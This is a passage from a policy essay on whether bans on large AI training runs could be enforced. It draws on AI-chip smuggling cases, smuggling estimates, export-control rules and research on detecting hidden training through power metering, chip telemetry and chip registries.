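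Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the research restrictions to keep the threshold from becoming outdated. If nobody improves training methods, the same amount of compute won't produce more capable models. The agreement's technical body would also test models from approved runs to see whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute. If they were, it could lower the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for 30 days.

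The restrictions might slow gradual progress considerably. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and they argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The restrictions would do less to prevent a sudden discovery. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A few people with ordinary computers might find the next such improvement, and they would be much harder to notice than a data centre.

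AI systems may also do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models available then did not obviously pose this risk, but much more capable models would already be in use if a ban began now. If those models could find better training methods, governments would also have to control how people ran them. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures than controlling training.

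### Compute as a measure of danger

Even a newly set threshold is a crude measure of danger. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model in late 2025, was trained with less than half the compute of the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American ones. Developers can also stay below a threshold by training a model on the outputs of a larger one, or by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. New York counts any later training a developer does on an existing model towards the total, which closes one loophole.

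Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The American order of June 2026 does rely on capability tests, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided. These views are compatible because officials can test a finished model before deciding on its release, but can't test a model before deciding whether to allow its training. Planned compute is a poor guide to danger, but officials can know it before training begins.

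*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to train AI systems and on the compute used to run them. Security features built into the chips would help enforce both caps. Below the caps, developers of the most capable systems would have to provide extensive guarantees of safety and control before building or releasing them. These developers would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm their systems caused even if nobody proved they were at fault.

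Aguirre's four main measures do not restrict research, so better methods would make his training cap less effective unless governments kept lowering it. His cap on running models would give some protection that Scher and colleagues' training limits do not, because chips that enforced it would limit the speed of even a model trained in secret.

### Who could still train large models lawfully

| Rule or proposal | Kind of rule | Threshold | Lawful route to training above it |
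|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report the run |
| EU AI Act | Reporting and risk management | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission and manage the risks |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish and follow the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Registration of large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | File a statement |
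| US arrangements of 2026 | Licensing of releases in practice | Cyber capability | No restriction on training |
| US chip controls | Export control | Chip performance | No restriction for those who have chips |
| Scher and colleagues, middle band | Licensing | 10²² FLOP | Get American and Chinese approval |
| Scher and colleagues, top band | Prohibition | 10²⁴ FLOP | Special exemption only |
| Aguirre | Prohibition above the caps | Caps on training and operation | None |

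Scher and colleagues' draft allows exemptions for activities that the technical body considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. A hospital group might get permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that wanted to build a more capable general-purpose model would have no lawful way to do so and would probably have the most to gain from evasion.

Even in the middle band, approvals might be rare, because each run needs the consent of two governments that distrust each other, and either could block a run just to hold back the other's companies. If they approved very few runs, developers of smaller models would have almost as much reason to hide as developers of large ones.

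The Ming licences of 1567 also excluded the most coveted route, to Japan, but merchants could profit by sailing to Manila instead. For a company competing to build the most capable model, permission to train one with 10²³ FLOP is a much worse substitute for a larger training run.

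## What smuggled AI chips show about enforcement gaps

Premise 4 is that a ban on unregistered training compute would have gaps comparable to those on the Ming coast. Nobody has tried such a ban, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China. If its officials can't keep chips from buyers they identified in advance, an authority trying to register every large cluster should expect gaps too.

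The controls are only a partial test of the premise, because they restrict chips and not training. They also don't apply inside China, where reselling the restricted chips is legal. A smuggler has to hide the chips only until they reach China, whereas someone breaking a ban on unregistered compute would have to hide a working data centre for weeks or months.

### How the chips leave lawful trade

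Most smuggled chips are first sold lawfully and then diverted to a forbidden buyer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) describes two main routes. In one, shell companies outside China buy fairly small quantities from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy large quantities directly from server makers, and re-export a portion. Because the cloud company keeps some chips in its data centre, an inspector has to count them to learn that others are missing.

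The largest indictment by April 2026 followed this general pattern. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware to a front company. The indictment alleges that this company could not store or use so many servers, and that brokers passed most of them on to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. The accusations are unproven.

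In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get servers to China. By mid-November, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

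Malaysia is a favoured transit country for smuggled AI chips. In 2025 it began to require permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips, under American pressure. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that on 15 October customs officers found 30 servers, declared as electric components, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The officers believe a syndicate was routing the servers from one Asian country to another, and they link the syndicate to five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers.

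Some of the trade is much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months, bundled into larger contracts. Sellers told reporters about relabelling shipments as tea or toys.

The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Prosecutors had announced no charges in the case by 17 November 2026. C4ADS repeats press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg reported that these imports included at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or with lawful buyers. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

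The Department of Justice (2026) described the history of the case in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

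Another 17 months passed before Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials, and had then held up the listing for months. The joint statement included a promise to correct inaccurate reporting but did not mention a pause. If the reports are accurate, the delay was partly due to unwillingness to enforce the rule, as at Shuangyu.

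### Counting chips that nobody declares

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they gave each unknown quantity, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values. A computer repeatedly picked a random value from each range and calculated the total, and the median is the middle of those totals.

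As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but sellers have reasons to exaggerate, and CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Epoch AI later made two estimates for the period through 2025, one from each end of the trade. To estimate diversion, it listed every public allegation that chips had left lawful channels, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. It reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

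To estimate resale, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. Following CNAS, it assumed that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
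| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The last row comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number for 2024, Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from CNAS, and all of them rely on much the same newspaper investigations.

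Estimates of chip smuggling also depend heavily on a few cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the chips on Epoch AI's list of allegations. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 alone was 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public and 312,000 afterwards. The assumption that a quarter of the smuggling has come to light rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

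### Why customs records can reveal smuggling

An estimate that didn't depend on newspaper reports would be more convincing, and trade statistics come close to providing one. When goods move between countries, one customs service should record an export and the other an import. Juniewicz's September 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared these records for servers in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

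A smuggler has good reason to produce that pattern. An honest declaration in Malaysia would leave evidence for American investigators and, since the permit rule, could lead to a seizure. The buyer in China has little to fear from declaring the same servers on arrival. We can therefore infer something about who wanted to hide the trade from which side's records are missing. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the opposite case, in which American records show fewer imports from China than China's export records imply. This is partly because importers under-report the goods, which American tariffs give them a reason to do.

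Mismatches also have innocent causes. Importing countries often include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually don't, but this can't account for a sixfold difference. Goods in transit are a better explanation, because a country may not count goods as exports if they only pass through a free trade zone. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore might appear in Malaysian records as an export to Singapore and in Chinese records as an import from Malaysia.

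The product categories are also a problem because customs codes for computers cover much more than AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier. The increase could mean that Malaysia had become a smuggling route or that companies were filling new data centres there, and the totals alone can't show which.

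But if the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices and chip mix that Epoch AI assumes for the Supermicro case. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. It would make the low estimates less plausible, especially since the gap concerns only one country. By contrast, C4ADS searched trade records for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. It found only 50 in three years, worth $13.4 million, apparently because few smugglers declare the chips by name.

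Barnett's worry that smuggled chips may leave no formal records is therefore only partly borne out. The chips seem to have left records in China, because Chinese customs officers did not object to them. If China joined an agreement on AI training, importers there would have to hide the chips too, and both the export and import records would be missing.

### The smuggler's margin and the agency's budget

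The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, had a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025, which the White House had asked Congress to raise to $313 million. CNAS put the bureau's budget for enforcing export controls at about $55 million. That enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though the bureau had taken on sanctions against Russia and the chip controls since 2022. CNAS also calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit.

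The resale price shows what the bureau is up against. Epoch AI notes that restricted chips may fetch 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in China. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for 1 and sells them for *m*, the authorities seize a share *p* of shipments, and the smuggler loses only the goods. Smuggling pays as long as

(1 − p) × m > 1, which means p < 1 − 1/m.

If smuggled chips resell for 1.5 times their purchase price, the authorities would have to seize a third of all shipments to make the trade unprofitable. If they resell for twice the purchase price, the authorities would have to seize half. Bribes, disguise and the risk of prison lower these figures, perhaps by a lot. Still, the suspected syndicate in Malaysia seems to have kept shipping after it lost 72 servers in June, which makes sense at such margins.

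Investigators are more likely to discover smuggling after the fact than to stop it. When they catch a repeat offender, they can find earlier shipments in the company's records, but by then those chips are in China. Discovery still matters for deterrence because it can lead to penalties. The Justice and Commerce Departments say that penalties across all export control cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, and CNAS estimated that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

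CNAS proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, much as the Ming had rewarded informers. It also recommended that exporters notify the bureau of every sale or transfer of controlled chips, and that chips carry software their owners could use to prove the chips were not in China. Without such measures, officials lose track of most chips after the first sale.

### Lawful substitutes

Smuggling is only one way for Chinese companies to obtain computing power. ChinaTalk's estimates for four sources add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

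| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

Renting chips was generally lawful until November 2026, as long as the user was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a forbidden purpose. Fortune (2025) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the matter.

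The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though a ChinaTalk article gives this as a reason for doubt. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to China matters little once the training data has arrived. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad, which a reader of the article raised, may be a bigger obstacle.

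*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip components, called dies, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Some of China's "domestic" chip supply may therefore also reflect a failure of the controls, one that none of the smuggling estimates count. Even so, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

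American policy on legal sales has changed several times, and smuggling seems to have changed with it. In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of restricted chips into China between then and July. After the United States lifted the restriction, grey-market demand appeared to fall, though Epoch AI can't tell whether it recovered once China limited H20 imports. The evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that buyers are less drawn to smuggled chips when they can legally buy ones worth having.

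In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

The United States then closed off the largest substitute. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips meant for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls, according to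 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule makes smuggling harder in the main transit countries, but it also gives Chinese companies a stronger motive to smuggle. Two weeks after it came into force, nobody could know which effect would be larger.

### Why a third of the stock is not a third of the trade

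Epoch AI's median implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's numbers imply about a quarter on the same basis, or 16 per cent with rented chips included. These shares are not the same measure as the leakage rate, L.

L normally takes the activity before a ban as its baseline, but the market for AI chips has grown so fast since 2022 that sales before the controls are no use for this. The right comparison is with the chips China would have bought if there had been no controls:

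L = smuggled chips / chips China would have bought without controls

Unlike L, the smuggled share of China's stock is measured against the chips China actually has, so it is misleading when a ban works well. If controls had cut China's purchases from 100 chips to a single smuggled one, smuggled chips would be 100 per cent of its stock, but L would be 0.01.

Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, but McGuire says Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue there before they began. The leading chip designers have supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ChinaTalk. If China had bought a fifth of that supply, it would have about four million H100-equivalents.

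| China's share of world supply without controls | Chips China would have bought | L at 290,000 smuggled | L at 660,000 | L at 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2 million | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 20 per cent | 4 million | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 25 per cent | 5 million | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

These numbers are rough because Nvidia's revenue in China included chips for video games, and American companies have since increased their spending so much that China's share might have shrunk even without the controls. But L rises above 0.5 only if smuggling is near the top of Epoch AI's range and China would have bought an unusually small share. With the median smuggling estimate, L would reach 0.5 only if China had wanted less than 7 per cent of world supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's actual share since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips, even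 with the controls in force.

Premise 3, that bans with gaps displace more than they prevent, is therefore probably false for chip smuggling. It is more plausible if we count lawful substitutes as displacement. The 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's total are 56 to 70 per cent of the four or five million China might have bought. On these figures, Chinese companies still got more than half of the computing power the controls might have denied them, mostly without breaking American law. A ban that covered rented computing and had China's support would cut off much of this supply.

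### Two readings of the same figures

CNAS concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. The best argument for this is that Epoch AI's median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. CNAS also found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Many of the others may have used chips that were legal when bought, so this is stronger evidence of dependence on foreign hardware than of smuggling.

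McGuire argues that the controls work, since China still has far less computing power than it needs. He points out that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has repeatedly said that its main constraint is access to computing power. Epoch AI's more recent figures support him. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and Huawei will probably produce less than 4 per cent as much of it as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

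The disagreement is mostly about whether to compare the smuggled chips with China's supply, to which they add a lot, or with the world's, of which they are about 3 per cent. The controls have failed to stop China from getting the means to train advanced models, but they have probably kept it well behind the United States in computing power. Rhodium expects the United States to have six times as much as China in 2027, or twelve times as much if it strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and renting and also stops licensing the H200. Enforcement could therefore make a considerable difference, although Rhodium does not separate the effect of smuggling from those of renting and H200 licensing.

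For a ban on training, the number of chips that one developer can gather in one place matters more than the national total. One Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another broker handled an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. The training times below assume that each order consisted of H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

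| H100s in one place | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96 days | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 2,400 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a ban with a low threshold. A company that bought 300 smuggled H100s could exceed the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about three months, and dozens of dealers have been selling chips in that quantity. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month would require diverting chips on the scale alleged in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Investigators noticed both, though Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until the year after the inquiry began.

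## Whether unregistered training could be detected

Smuggled chips help someone defy a ban on training only if the chips can run for weeks or months without the authority noticing. The authority has to tell forbidden training from lawful work at the data centres it knows about, and it has to find the ones nobody has declared. Researchers have made much more progress on known sites, where an inspector can read a meter or check a record.

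### Checking what a known site declares

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the owner of a large cluster could keep running existing models and, with approval, train small ones. The building and the chips look the same in either case, so an inspector would learn little from touring the site. Verification, meaning the checks an authority or treaty partner uses to find out whether others are obeying a rule, would therefore begin with a workload declaration. The operator would list the jobs it ran, how many chips each one used and how long it took.

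An inspector can test part of a declaration by repeating some of the training, as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The operator saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals during training. The inspector chooses one interval, starts from the copy saved at its beginning, and repeats the training on the declared data. The result should match the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences.

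A sample of the intervals is enough. If a share f of them is false and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a tenth of the intervals were false, 30 checks would expose the fraud 96 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred were false, the inspector would need about 300 checks to be almost as sure.

Re-running can't reveal a job that the operator left off the list. To catch that, the authority has to compare the declared jobs with all the work the chips could have done. If the records of a site with 10,000 H100s left 5 per cent of the chips' time unexplained, that time would be enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in 58 days, at the chip speed assumed earlier, but reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost 16 years. Records good enough to enforce the American reporting thresholds could therefore be far too loose to enforce the upper limit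 in Scher and colleagues' draft.

### Physical signs of training

An authority that distrusts the list can look for signs of training in the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, none of which exposes the model or its data. They recorded nine readings a second during 1,404 runs of about 160 jobs on nine chip models, and built a program to distinguish training from other jobs.

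The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the jobs that were not training. On types of disguised training that were new to it, its accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent. On the hardest disguised jobs, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

These figures assume the readings are genuine. A cloud company checking on its customers can generally trust the readings, because the customers don't control the hardware. But an authority checking on the cloud company can trust them only if the chips have protections that stop their owner from altering the readings.

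A power meter avoids this difficulty, because the authority can own the meter and fit it to the cable that supplies the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what such a meter would record. In a large training run, the chips all calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. They repeat this cycle about once a second. Running a finished model for many users also makes the power fluctuate, but usually not at regular intervals.

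The beat of a real run drifts, for instance when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. A test that looks for a beat at one fixed frequency will therefore lose it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone that wanders. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest value of

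score = average of (how far the chosen frequency stands out − penalty for changing frequency).

Noise can produce a high value in one frame but seldom keeps the score high along a smooth path. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1 per cent of honest five-minute stretches would exceed it. At that setting, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. A fixed-frequency test caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 per cent of those whose beat drifted moderately.

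The meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detector caught only a third of the runs. Electricity companies' billing meters, which typically record use every 15 or 30 minutes, would be useless for this.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to defeat it. In 43 of 46 tests, the detector caught at least 95 per cent of the five-minute stretches. The strongest disguise they found, which they tested separately, hid 73 per cent of the stretches.

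Training runs last much longer than five minutes, though, so weak evidence can accumulate. A day has 288 five-minute stretches. At the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, while a site where 5 per cent of stretches looked suspicious would set off about 14. Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores in a stricter test, designed to wrongly flag no more than one honest site in a thousand. It caught 44 per cent of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13 per cent would have gone undetected however long the test continued.

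With that disguise, the operator also needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality in trials with a very small model. If the same were true of larger models, a run that would otherwise take 12 days on 2,400 H100s would take 23, and the authority would have almost twice as long to find it by other means.

All the detection rates come from simulated power data, because operators don't publish measurements of whole facilities. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own simulation of how finished models use power. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may also use power in a regular pattern, so false alarms could be more common in real facilities than in the simulations. The results cover only training in which all the chips work in step, which is how developers normally train large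 models.

The detector also can't measure the size of a run. If a site has permission to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, signs of training in its power use are not evidence of wrongdoing. Power metering is therefore most useful at sites that have declared no training. At other sites, the authority would still depend on declarations and re-running.

### How many alarms would be real

Compliant sites would probably far outnumber those hiding training, so even a low false-alarm rate could make a sizeable share of the alarms false. Suppose there were 1,000 compliant sites and two hiding training under the strongest disguise, which inspectors would have an 87 per cent chance of detecting at each site in a day-long round of checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, one round would produce on average one false alarm (1,000 × 0.001) and about 1.7 real detections (2 × 0.87). About 64 per cent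 of the alarms would be real, and inspectors would have about three visits to make.

| Test | False alarms from 1,000 honest sites | Detections from 2 hidden runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering for a day, 0.1 per cent false alarms | 1 | 1.7 | 64 per cent |
| The same, if real buildings gave 1 per cent | 10 | 1.7 | 15 per cent |
| Chip readings, 3.06 per cent false alarms | 31 | 2.0 | 6 per cent |

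The last row applies Rahman and Tajdari's overall rates for single jobs to whole sites. This understates how well their method could work, since an authority could combine readings from thousands of chips, but it shows that "98.2 per cent accuracy" means little without a false-alarm rate.

Acting on every five-minute alarm would be impractical, because at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 honest sites would set off 2,880 alarms a day. An authority that restarted the day-long test each morning would get about 365 false alarms a year from the same sites. Kimpson and colleagues' test is meant to run continuously, which in theory keeps the chance of ever flagging a particular honest site below 0.1 per cent. This holds only if one false alarm at a site doesn't make another more likely. A machine that happened to produce a training-like beat for weeks would violate that condition.

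If there were only a few alarms per round, the authority could follow up each one with a visit instead of treating it as proof of guilt. These visits would matter most if there were no hidden runs, because every alarm would then be false.

### Following the chips

Meters are no help at a site the authority has never heard of. It can begin the search with production records, since only a few factories make high-end chips. A chip registry would then record who owns each chip and where it is, and owners would have to report every sale or move. At any time,

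missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips destroyed.

A chip registry would have to be very accurate to reveal unregistered training. The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, so an error of 1 per cent amounts to 200,000, twice as many as a developer would need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A new registry would also be incomplete from the start, because hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are already unaccounted for. It should be more accurate for chips made after it opens.

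Inspectors can check a registry by sampling, using the same arithmetic as for re-running. If 5 per cent of the chips registered at a site were missing, inspectors who looked for 59 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Such a check would have exposed the front companies in the smuggling cases.

Between visits, the authority could check the chips' locations remotely through ping-based verification. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, the chip sends back a reply that identifies it, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,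 concluded that software for this seemed feasible and fairly cheap, and recommended combining it with a central registry.

In 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough comparison of ways to track AI chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET study. He and his colleagues assessed inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only in-person inspections and ping-based checks met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

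CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to compare how many diverted chips inspections and pings would detect for the same money. Pings detected at least as many in every scenario. Feldgoise says ping checks have serious limitations, and he still wants inspectors to follow up the leads they produce. He expects ping checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much.

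Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. The location also doesn't show who is using the chip, which is a serious gap for a ban on training. Nvidia's own tracking tool relies on signed reports that work only on the company's two latest generations of chip, which excludes the H100.

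The checks also depend on each chip holding a secret key that proves its identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could obtain its key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and in small-scale tests they recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

The most useful signal for enforcing a ban on training might be that a registered chip has stopped responding. The chip could be broken, switched off or in the wrong hands, and any of these would justify asking its registered owner about it. This method would not detect chips that were never registered.

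### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department impose this requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one.

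The chip industry opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the Act requires. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

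Nvidia objected publicly, saying it wanted no "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. This addresses the fear of kill switches but leaves open whether a tracking system could have security flaws of its own.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, but Nvidia's recent conduct has weakened that claim. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make its tracking tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States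 that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were equivalent to three H100s, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the world's stock, and Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement.

Some critics think the Act requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, discusses the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets the department choose "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice.

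Even a strict version of the Act would apply only to chips that leave the United States, but most of the world's AI computing power is inside the country. A ban on unregistered compute would also have to cover chips in places such as Virginia and Texas, and chips that Huawei makes.

### Power bills, informers and surprise visits

A search can also start from the buildings, because the chips use a lot of power. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, while an average American home uses about 1.2.

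| H100s at one site | Power needed | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 19 |
| 300 | 0.4 megawatts | 350 |
| 2,400 | 3.4 megawatts | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 117,000 |

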